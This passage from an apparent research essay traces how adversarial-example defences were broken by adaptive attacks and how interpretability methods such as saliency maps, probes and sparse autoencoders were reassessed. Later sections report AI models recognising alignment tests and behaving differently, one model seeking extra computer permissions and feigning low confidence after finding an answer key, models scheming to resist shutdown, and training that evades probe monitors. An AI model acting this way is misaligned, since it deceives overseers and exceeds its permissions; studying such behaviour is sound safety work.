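Papernot and colleagues proposed one of the best-known early defences in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They trained a network whose final scores were divided by a large number, the temperature, before the softmax turned them into probabilities. They then trained a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and set the temperature back to 1 when using it. Distillation reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They also reported, as a good sign, that the gradients had shrunk by factors of up to $10^{30}$.

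Carlini and Wagner showed that the attacks failed because the gradients were tiny, and that the network was still nearly as vulnerable as an ordinary one. A network trained at temperature 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times as large. On average, the absolute values of its scores added up to 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. At temperature 1, such large scores push the softmax to its extremes, where it is almost perfectly flat.

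Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's score leads by 5. The slope of its probability with respect to that lead is about 0.007. Multiplying every score by 100 raises the lead to 500 and reduces the slope to about $10^{-217}$, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The attack then stops because it has no slope to follow. But the multiplication does not change which score is highest, so any altered image that fooled the network before would still fool it.

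In July 2016, eight months after the defence appeared, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, undid most of this scaling and fooled a distilled digit classifier on 96.4% of images. The attacks in their longer August paper succeeded on every digit and CIFAR-10 image under all three distance measures. Distillation may have helped slightly, since the average Euclidean change needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.33 to 0.60. But the temperature, which had seemed to control robustness, had almost no correlation with the size of the change needed.

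### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 researchers routinely tested new defences with strong gradient-based attacks, and some defences appeared to resist them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the network's weights and how the defence works. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. Like distillation, they hid the gradient that standard attacks follow but did not remove the weakness.

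A defence can deprive an attacker of a useful slope in three ways. It may include a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that the slope calculated on one run is misleading on the next. Or it may pass the image through so many calculations that the slope becomes extremely small or large. In each case, Athalye and colleagues recovered an approximate slope and attacked again. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

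| Defence | Data | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding each colour value as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Replacing the image with a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Rebuilding the image from altered or borrowed patches and pixels | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
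| Resizing and padding the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, was one of the two defences that did not rely on the effect. Used alone, it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same limit as in the table, so adding the encoding had weakened the defence. The encoded network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

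The paper lists five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradients:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many. The longer attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks, which do not use the network's internals, do better than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker has more information.
- An attack with no limit on the change does not always succeed. It should, because it could replace the image altogether.
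- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- Raising the limit on the change does not raise the attack's success rate.

These checks take little effort, and one of the original papers had already reported a warning sign. Its white-box attack left the encoded, adversarially trained network with 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples generated on another network reduced it to 67%. Other papers had not tested their defences enough. One used only a single-step attack against a randomised defence, and another dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list of checks might not catch every case.

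### Thirteen later defences

The criticism changed how researchers tested defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Evaluation guidelines had also circulated by then. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences that had passed review at three leading conferences to find out whether the defences themselves had improved.

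The researchers broke all thirteen defences, at least in part, and reduced most of them to the accuracy of an undefended or otherwise ordinary baseline. Two related defences kept some robustness, with one falling from 30% to 11% and the other from 55% to 37%. The researchers had chosen the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they reported every one they chose.

They needed no new techniques and called the problem "methodological rather than technical". Many of the original teams had reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence without redesigning it. Others had given their attack a goal that did not match a real attacker's. For example, one defence used a separate detector for each class to reject suspicious images. Its designers' attack tried to fool the detectors for every incorrect class, although fooling one would have been enough, so it wasted much of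 the permitted change to the image.

Another team wrote its own version of a standard attack and left out the step that takes only the sign of the gradient. The team later said the omission was intentional. Two forms of the attack that normally perform within a few percentage points of each other then succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues noticed the gap, found the omission in the code, and designed a simpler attack that reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero.

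People continued to rely on obfuscated gradients after the problem was known. One of the thirteen defences, from 2020, was deliberately designed to deprive attackers of useful gradients. Tramèr and colleagues warned against treating any attack as a standard test, because someone can always build a defence that stops a particular attack but is not robust.

### What survived

Adversarial training has lasted because it works on the weakness directly. In its standard form, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the error on the worst permitted version of each image:

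$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the error and $\delta$ is the change to the image. The inner maximum can't be computed exactly in practice, so an attack approximates it at each training step. Training therefore takes several times as much computation, and it protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

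Certified defences provide a proof that no permitted change to a given image can alter the network's answer. Proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacks give an upper bound, so together they can narrow it to a small range. One certified network from 2020 has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10, and the best attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%. The guarantee came with a large loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs, of which the network classified only 44.73% correctly. The best adversarially trained network of that year scored 65.87% under attack, but without a proof.

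Researchers also standardised the tests. AutoAttack (2020) runs four attacks that need no tuning, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank defences. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop. Unless they have provable guarantees, such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. A 2021 network scored 71.28% against AutoAttack, which would have been a record by almost five percentage points. RobustBench flagged the result as potentially unreliable, and adversarial examples made on a related network reduced the score to 64.20%.

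*Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that automatically screens for warning signs, including masked gradients and suspicious gaps between white-box and black-box attack results, before it runs a full evaluation. Such a tool can catch known mistakes, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic test can replace an attack designed by hand for the specific defence.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

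The leaderboard records several years of progress on one measure, and the interpretability cases have no such record. The figures for 2018 to 2023 come from a copy of its CIFAR-10 table on Carlini's website, under the title *Initial Query*.

| Year | Best robust accuracy among that year's models | Rise in the record, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 15.5 |
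| 2020 | 65.87% | 6.3 |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 0.7 |
| 2022 | 65.79% | None |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 4.5 |
| 2024 | 75.28% | 4.2 |

The record rose by an average of 11 points a year until 2020 and by a little over 2 points a year from then until 2024. It was nearly flat for the two years to the end of 2022 but then rose by almost nine points, so it would have been premature to declare the field finished at the end of 2022.

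Bunzel (2026, *VanillaBench*) surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026 and found that its newest model dated from 2024. The best robust accuracy was still 75.28% on CIFAR-10, and 62.12% on ImageNet under a perturbation limit half as large. Researchers may have been unable to beat these results in the intervening two years, or they may have lost interest in the benchmark.

The later gains were expensive. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, but the 2023 record used another 50 million synthetic images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, then used 500 million training samples to reach 73.71%. From many smaller training runs, they estimated how the error $L$ depends on the number of weights $N$ and the number of training images $D$. With synthetic images of ideal quality, their formula is

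$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

As the network and data grow, the first two terms shrink ever more slowly and $E$ stays constant, so the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting close to that limit would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as the record-setting network used.

The benchmark seems partly responsible for the limit. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong, and the team judged that 727 of them no longer fitted their original labels, some because they now looked like a different animal. Assuming people would correctly classify every image that the network did, their average accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three colleagues are a small sample, but their results suggest that a perfect score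 is neither possible nor desirable. Without the 727 images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

Making networks and datasets larger therefore looks close to saturated as an approach on its own, since it adds little robustness for the resources it takes. Other kinds of work still improved results. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous best network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on, and they beat it by almost a point with a network less than a third of its size and the same training compute.

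*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining. It adds a step that replaces activations close to their average with the average itself, which removes small variations an attacker might exploit. The step has zero gradient near the average, one of the properties that made earlier defences look stronger than they were. Confidence in the gain therefore depends on the strength of the adaptive attacks it has withstood.

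The record also leaves out how much accuracy robust networks lose on ordinary photographs. The network with 75.28% robust accuracy classifies 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best standard network. Some of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust networks with standard ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. About half of these comparisons, across all the datasets, used a similar design rather than the same one, so the exact losses are uncertain.

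Researchers are also still studying the causes of the problem. Salvatore and colleagues examined the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural photographs of one class occupy about 20, so almost any image is close to something the network would call a cat. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust, although even the best were far from the human figure. This does not establish that shrinking the sets would make a network robust, but it gives researchers something to try besides more data.

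The difficulty extends beyond image classifiers. Bartoldson and colleagues note that researchers working on language model safeguards have discussed whether making these models robust is practical at all.

### How researchers recognise a failure

A successful attack is easy to check. Anyone with the original and altered images can confirm that the changes are within the limit, then run the network and check its output. When Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the teams behind the thirteen defences, twelve replied, and all confirmed the results. The claims were also precise enough to refute. A typical claim states an accuracy, a limit on the change and what the attacker knows, so an attack that meets those conditions and pushes accuracy well below the stated figure disproves it.

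Surviving an attack is much weaker evidence about a defence than failing one because, as Athalye and colleagues observe, a defender must rule out every successful attack and an attacker needs to find only one. Adversarial training has earned some trust by withstanding years of attempts to break it, but only certified defences come with a proof of robustness.

Interpretability has no equivalent of the altered image that fools a defended classifier and so shows that the defence has failed. When guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test, researchers disagreed about whether the method or the test was at fault. SAEs scored highly on random networks, but this discredited the scores more clearly than it discredited SAEs. Removing a latent can show that its description is wrong, but researchers have not agreed how many descriptions must be wrong before the method itself counts as a failure.

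The difference is partly one of convention. Researchers on adversarial examples agreed to treat images separated by a small numerical distance as looking the same. The 727 mislabelled images show that this is not always true, but the agreement gave researchers a test that the designers of a broken defence would accept. Without such a test, a bad method can survive longer. The first published break of defensive distillation came after eight months. Guided backpropagation was in use for two years before anyone noticed that its maps hardly depended on the class, and for four before the randomisation tests. A few years without a decisive refutation are therefore weaker evidence for an interpretability method than for a defence that many people have tried to break.

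## Publication counts, researchers' statements and laboratory decisions

Without such a test, interpretability researchers decide for themselves when to stop working on a method. The number of papers, what people wrote at the time and laboratories' plans provide evidence of those decisions.

### Counts of papers

The longest series of publication counts is for adversarial examples. In the abstract of a 2019 talk, Carlini said there were over 1,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, with more than one added each day. Carlini's public list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025. Waseda University's *New pages* describes an automatic continuation of the list, in which a classifier trained on the old entries selects new papers by the words they use. By 1 September 2026, this continuation contained another 2,806 papers, about eight a day.

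Research on the problem therefore kept growing long after the demonstrations of 2018 and 2020 that published defences failed. But the list covers attacks as well as defences, and its subjects have widened. The 226 papers from August 2026 include work on jailbreaks, poisoned document collections for chatbots, and written signs that hijack robots. The classifier also includes papers that only share some vocabulary, such as one on protecting websites from malicious database queries. Over much of the same period, the RobustBench record for CIFAR-10 did not improve, so a high count of papers is compatible with little progress on the best-measured part of a problem.

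Carlini (2022) had made a similar complaint in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*. Cryptographers produced a "basically perfect" cipher in less than six years, Carlini argued, but after more than six years adversarial machine learning researchers were still publishing defences "that are broken by undergrads". Carlini did see some progress. People who tried hard could now evaluate a defence properly, and provable robustness on ImageNet had come as a surprise.

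Lamsiyah and colleagues collected 199 records on the use of SAEs in language research and kept 138 studies after removing duplicates and papers outside their scope. One study dates from 2023, and the table sorts the others by main topic.

| Main topic | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for describing and testing latents | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Dictionary design | 5 | 12 | 10 |
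| Circuits and reasoning | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Text analysis | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Speech and multimodal models | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 18 | 53 | 66 |

Most of the increase in 2026 came from applying SAEs to new kinds of model. Ten of the thirteen extra papers concern speech or models that combine text with images or sound. The number of papers on dictionary design, where Chanin found that benchmarks could barely distinguish similar variants, was on course to be about the same as the year before.

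Lamsiyah and her colleagues warn against reading the figures as a growth curve. They dated each study by the version they cited, so a study that first appeared as a preprint can be counted in a later year. For example, they cite the test of SAEs on random transformers as a 2026 paper, although it first circulated in January 2025. That test is also a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, so not every paper on the method supports it. The counts are good evidence that SAE research did not collapse after the critical results of early 2025, but poor evidence of how fast it grew.

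In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) counted publications on explainable AI, the larger field that includes saliency maps, by searching databases for fixed phrases. In Web of Science, "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 22 publications for 2018, the year of the randomisation tests, then 934 for 2022, 1,274 for 2023 and 1,963 for 2024. The field grew after those tests, but these figures do not separate saliency maps from other kinds of explanation, so saliency's share of the field could have fallen.

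Searches for "mechanistic interpretability", a phrase that covers most SAE research and now often probing too, returned only 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain that such counts are unreliable because much of the work appeared on blogs and forums, which the databases leave out, and many researchers do not use the phrase. It can also mean something else in medicine and biology, and one of their searches returned a study of brain tumours. The counts also end before the main criticisms of SAEs appeared.

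A wave depends on a method's share of its field's work. None of the counts measures that share, because AI research as a whole grew throughout these years.

### Early critics of sparse autoencoders

People criticised SAEs while enthusiasm for them was still rising. On 5 May 2024, a safety researcher outside the AI companies published ten predictions, each with a probability, about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve. The paper, on Claude 3 Sonnet, appeared later that month. The researcher judged that it had achieved the first three, including a proof of concept for a useful task, but had not, for example, found and removed a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could.

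Everything the researcher had rated above 50% happened and everything rated below 50% did not, yet the verdict was that the paper had fallen short of expectations. The scoring explains this. An achievement with predicted probability $p$ earned the paper $1-p$ points, and a failure cost it $p$ points, so with three achievements the total was

$$3 - \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i = -0.74$$

The researcher's probabilities must have added up to 3.74 expected achievements, slightly more than the three the researcher counted. The more serious complaint was that Anthropic had shown selected examples without comparing SAEs with other ways of editing a model. Some readers replied that it mattered to learn whether SAEs worked on a large model at all. One pointed out that independent researchers could run the missing comparisons but not an experiment on that scale.

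In August 2024, a Stanford researcher who later co-wrote *AxBench* warned on Twitter that the rapid convergence on SAEs seemed premature, because SAEs had no record of successes that justified neglecting other methods. In 2026, the same researcher said that people had equated interpretability with SAEs from about 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. That period began with Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic strengthened latents for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model mentioned the bridge in all its answers.

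By this account, most negative results had little effect until influential insiders began to criticise SAEs, and opinion then became too negative. Junior researchers who had thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach now heard that SAEs were useless, although the evidence showed only that they were good for fewer things than people had hoped.

The dates do not show that insiders changed the field's direction. DeepMind researchers contributed to two of the three comparisons on practical tasks, so the strongest evidence and the insiders' change of mind came at almost the same time, and either could have caused the shift. The Stanford researcher works on a competing family of methods and was recalling events more than a year later. The August 2024 warning is better evidence, because its author could not yet know how the comparisons would turn out.

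Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, put more emphasis on accumulated problems. Sharkey borrowed a model from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, in which researchers work within shared concepts and methods until unsolved anomalies pile up and cause a crisis. Sharkey called the smaller versions of this cycle waves, and counted two in mechanistic interpretability:

- **About 2012 to 2021.** Researchers looked for meaningful structure in single neurons. The crisis came from polysemantic neurons.
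- **From 2022.** Researchers explained those neurons by superposition and used SAEs and similar methods to undo it. The crisis began in 2025.

The anomalies of the second wave included feature splitting and absorption, features that need more than one dimension, and mixed results on practical tasks. Researchers also lacked a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey thought DeepMind's negative results were the last straw. On this view, the announcement mattered because so many problems had already built up, as well as because it came from DeepMind.

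Sharkey divides the field's history into waves by ideas, not by each topic's share of the work. The first wave includes both studies of neurons and the 2013 paper that introduced gradient maps, so saliency maps would not count as a separate precedent for SAEs under this scheme.

Sharkey also expected more real progress from the second wave and saw good work continuing within it. Sharkey suggested parameter decomposition as a possible third wave. This method splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into simple parts that add up to the original weights. Only a few of the parts should be needed on any one input. Sharkey's own team was developing the method and acknowledged that it could not yet handle large models.

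### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, nine months after giving SAEs a lower priority, the DeepMind team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. It explained the decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now chose problems that seemed important for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and measured progress with what it called proxy tasks. In one task, researchers train a model to have a secret goal, and colleagues try to discover it.

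These tasks are much closer to downstream tasks than to the proxy metrics, such as reconstruction error, that the team had come to distrust. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping to find an interpretable version of any activation. Its members felt that, in the six months after Anthropic's first SAE paper, they had learned little about whether this was possible. They had found designs with lower reconstruction error, but did not know what the remaining error meant or how low it had to be.

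The team learned more from practical tasks. SAEs did badly at classification and unlearning but well at revealing unexpected things, such as latents that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or place. The team concluded that SAEs were not "useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment", which does not amount to a refutation of the method.

The DeepMind team's main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave in alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector (a direction associated with being tested) from its activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, although in 2024 the DeepMind team would have predicted that they would help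 with such an abstract concept. The team noted that the vector might itself contain something related to misbehaviour, but did not think this explained the result.

Google DeepMind credited Stephen Casper, Chris Potts and others with having made many of these points earlier. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers now work this way. The figure is uncertain, as the project behind it, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), spent only about two hours on each entry. This entry also lists Sharkey, whose work on parameter decomposition is closer to the ambition that DeepMind gave up.

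### Objections to the pragmatic approach

A reader of the DeepMind essay objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that a demand for results within ten years might have put them off. The team conceded that this might be true and said its members disagreed about it. But it argued that most interpretability researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, so the field would gain more if the next researcher to choose a project picked a practical problem.

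This reply depends on how many people do each kind of work, which the team admitted it found hard to judge. The team also distinguished curiosity-driven research in general from attempts at complete reverse engineering, which may be much rarer. If few people are attempting complete reverse engineering, there is less reason to move the next researcher away from it.

The team's leading example also partly supports the critics. The research on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Jack Lindsey's group, which did the work, finds measurable tasks helpful for checking a result at the end, but not for guiding the research. Another of its projects began with a vague question about the character that a chatbot adopts, and produced nothing measurable for a month or two. Google DeepMind, which reported all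 this itself, attributed the group's success partly to unusually good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where discoveries are easier to make. It advised most researchers to limit free exploration to a few weeks.

Another critic thought that researchers would still have the difficulty of working with a model's internals, but would also have to compete with often simpler methods that treat the model as a closed box. Projects that improved understanding of networks without raising a score would then lose support. The DeepMind team had partly anticipated this by allowing tasks that test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. Researchers can only do well on such a test once their insight yields a prediction, so it does not help at the earliest stage of research.

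Researchers also disagree about how long to wait for results. The Stanford researcher who had warned about SAEs in 2024 thought about four years was too short a trial for a goal as large as reverse-engineering a language model, which might take forty years or more. The DeepMind team thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough that it favoured work that would produce results by then. Someone who accepts the team's view of the evidence but expects AGI much later could reasonably make the opposite decision.

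### Dates without causes

The order of some events is clear from their dates. Public criticism of SAEs began in May 2024, ten months before DeepMind lowered their priority. The number of SAE papers had still not visibly fallen by October 2026, a year and a half after DeepMind's decision. Papers take months to write and publish, and researchers who have learned a technique have reason to keep using it, so output is a slow indicator at best.

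The order of events does not show why people changed course. Several things changed in 2025 besides the evidence on SAEs. Google DeepMind also said that models had begun to behave in ways worth investigating, such as scheming to cheat or resist shutdown, and that existing techniques were difficult to apply to models that reason at length and use tools. It considered the promise of the new work, rather than the failings of the old, the strongest argument for moving.

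Statements made at the time are also selective evidence. People choose which reasons to give for a decision, and they remember warnings that came true more readily than those that did not. The critics of May and August 2024 deserve credit for what they wrote, but nobody has collected similar warnings about methods that went on to succeed.

### Present uses

Linear probes have become a routine tool for monitoring models. Google DeepMind lists monitoring with little compute and preventing misuse among their applications. Linear probes suit this work because they reuse activations the model has already computed, adding little more than one multiplication and one addition per activation value.

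According to a 2026 survey of current techniques on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used a probe to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview recognised it was being tested between 8% and 17% of the time. Suppressing the signal the probe detected modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The blog noted that nobody knew how much of the model's awareness the intervention had removed.

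The old disputes about probing matter less when a probe is used as a monitor than when it is used to support a theory of language, because a monitor has to predict accurately on the inputs it will receive, whether or not the model uses the property as the probe's designer imagines. However, training can defeat a monitor in a way that resembles an adaptive attack. If developers penalise a model during training for whatever a probe detects, the model may learn to represent the same thing in another direction, where the probe no longer detects it.

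SAEs are used in audits to suggest explanations for unexpected behaviour. Anthropic used one to examine a case in which Mythos tried to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on. Latents for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure were active at the time, which suggested that the model had represented the danger and continued anyway. Suppressing the latents for risk and unsafe code made the model more aggressive, plausibly because they also contributed to the reasoning that normally restrains it. The descriptions of the latents may have been accurate, but they were misleading about the effect of suppressing them.

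Two successors to the SAE, the transcoder and the crosscoder, keep the large dictionary and the small number of active latents. Whereas a transcoder imitates one component, a crosscoder reads several layers at once. If $x^{l}$ is the activation vector at layer $l$, its latents are

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} M^{l}x^{l} + b\Big)$$

and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activations of one or more layers. With a single layer, this is the encoder of an ordinary SAE. The advantage is that one latent can stand for a feature that persists through the network, which separate SAEs would find again in every layer.

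Anthropic seemed to switch from SAEs to these methods in March 2025, and its researchers used transcoders that span several layers to discover that a model can plan ahead without saying so. It later used an SAE on Mythos, however. The DeepMind team found that transcoders and crosscoders have much the same strengths and weaknesses as SAEs, and expected its lessons to apply to all three. If that is right, switching from one to another is a change of tool within the same line of research.

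The Mythos audit also used a newer technique, the activation verbalizer, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain English. When Mythos came across an answer key, the verbalizer described it as going to give the right answer with low confidence to avoid looking suspicious, and Mythos did so. But a verbalizer tends to guess when it cannot interpret an activation, and its users cannot trace which part of an activation led to a given description.

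Researchers also still use saliency maps in applied fields, as in the recent work on aerial photographs and weather forecasts. In both cases they ran tests derived from the 2018 randomisation tests, so tests that were first used to criticise the method have become part of its ordinary use.

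## Which warning signs recurred, and how far they predict

A warning sign is something people could observe that might have helped them predict that researchers would scale down their claims for a method. The four cases suggest six candidates, and the table gives the date when each was first visible.

| Sign | Saliency maps | Probing classifiers | Sparse autoencoders | Adversarial defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
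| Plausible output where there is nothing to find | 2018: maps of randomised networks | 2016: probes on an untrained network | January 2025: latents from random transformers | Doubtful. Nearest match, 2016: a network reported as robust was hardly more so than an ordinary one |
| Success judged by looks or by a proxy metric | 2013: overlap with the object in the photograph | By 2018: probe accuracy | 2023: reconstruction and description scores | 2015: accuracy under existing attacks |
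| Simple baselines catch up | 2018: edge detector, random removal of pixels | 2018: averaged word vectors | January 2025: prompting, difference in means | 2018: adversarial training alone |
| Results change with irrelevant details | By 2017: slight noise in the image | 2020: settings of the probe | 2025: random seed | Doubtful. 2020: two near-identical attacks disagreed about one defence |
| Many variants while validity stays open | 2014–2017 | Doubtful. Many new tasks, fewer new designs | 2024 | By 2018 |
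| Critics ignored until insiders agree | Doubtful. Makers of saliency methods were among the first critics | Absent. Most critics used probes themselves | Doubtful. Warnings from May 2024, but insiders produced much of the later evidence | Absent. Testing changed soon after the criticism |

The first four signs appeared in all three interpretability cases, and so did the fifth if new probing tasks count as variants. The sixth has the least support.

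Few of the warning signs appeared well in advance. Null results, strong baselines and unstable results mostly appeared in the papers that undercut the claims, or at about the same time. The earlier signs were that researchers relied on proxies and produced variants quickly. These were visible up to five years ahead for saliency maps, but little more than a year ahead for SAEs.

A missing null test has the advantage of being visible from the start, but it is not a reliable warning sign. It would have correctly flagged guided backpropagation. For probing and SAEs, checking whether anyone had run a null test would have been falsely reassuring. Alain and Bengio had already probed an untrained network in 2016, and SAEs passed a null test on a one-layer model in 2023, more than a year before Heap and colleagues tested larger models.

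### Explanations with a single cause

If every case went wrong for the same reason, the cases would be more informative than their small number suggests, because researchers could check a new method for that cause directly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the cause is complexity. Like the weather, a network has a huge number of parts with weak non-linear connections, and meteorologists do not forecast rain by tracking individual molecules. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, whereas a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could fully describe what the model does, a much smaller model should be able to do the same thing. A short summary also leaves out rare cases, where many of the dangers lie.

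Hendrycks and Hiscott list five lines of work whose early promise faded, including saliency maps and SAEs. In one, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT seemed to share a theme, but the theme disappeared when researchers switched to a different dataset. In another, researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on mechanistic interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and want fewer resources to go to it.

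Several of the failures in the table also occur in very simple systems. Integrated gradients traces the digit even in a linear model, guided backpropagation redraws its input in a network with one layer of random filters, and an SAE can merge "animal" and "dog" when there are only two features to find. The fault in these examples lies with the method, so complexity is a poor account of the failures in the table, though it may well limit how complete an explanation can be.

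Research habits are another proposed explanation. One researcher argued in a short forum post that people who build more capable models can work quickly because public benchmarks soon expose bad ideas, and that interpretability researchers adopted the same habits without such benchmarks. The post cites a study that applied standard neuroscience tools to a 6502 microprocessor, a chip that is completely understood. The tools produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip works.

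The history of adversarial defences counts against this explanation, because researchers had a clear number to improve and still reported false successes for years. A reader of the post suggested testing interpretability methods on networks that contain a known algorithm. But a network trained realistically may not learn the intended algorithm, and forcing it to do so may make it unrealistic.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace the failures to how developers train models. Standard training teaches a model only to predict, not to keep concepts in separate variables or to respond sensibly when a word is missing. Their model, Steerling-8B, makes part of each prediction from labelled concepts and is trained on text with masked words, so a missing word is a normal input. On benchmarks it came within about 10% of the average for models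 of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

Training of this kind could address the objection that blanking out part of an input puts a network in an unnatural state. It would not fix guided backpropagation, because the flaw is in how that method calculates saliency maps.

### Missing controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a more hopeful diagnosis, that interpretability researchers have been doing statistics without the usual safeguards. It distinguishes four kinds of failure:

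- **Estimation error.** The result varies with the seed or the sample, or it is one chance success among many tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch.** The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, for example by treating probe accuracy as evidence that a network uses a property.

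Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and null tests deal with much of the mismatch. The paper's null test applies a method to the real network and to $B$ randomised ones, then calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

A small value means that the real network's score would be unusual for a random network. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

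The paper applied this test to three probing tasks. When probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, every layer of BERT did far better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. Probes also predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model, and its final layers clearly beat the randomised versions. This last result matters because it shows that the control does not reject every finding.

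Non-identifiability is harder to fix. Suppose a network receives an input $X$ that is either on or off. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, copy $X$, and the output is on if either unit is on. An explanation that mentions only $A$ predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only $B$. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because the two are equally simple.

An experiment can settle which explanation is right. Forcing $A$ on while $X$ is off turns the output on, which the explanation with only $B$ fails to predict. Forcing $B$ on rules out the explanation with only $A$. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations. The paper also proposes a single main cause of the problem, non-identifiability, but better experiments can sometimes remove it.

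This account fits the table better than complexity does. Two SAEs with different latents and similar reconstruction errors illustrate non-identifiability. Adversarial defences, which the paper does not discuss, fit the mismatch category, because researchers measured accuracy under the attacks they had tried but made claims about every permitted change. But four categories this broad would cover most failures in any science, so the fit is only modest evidence for the diagnosis.

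### Brain imaging after the dead salmon

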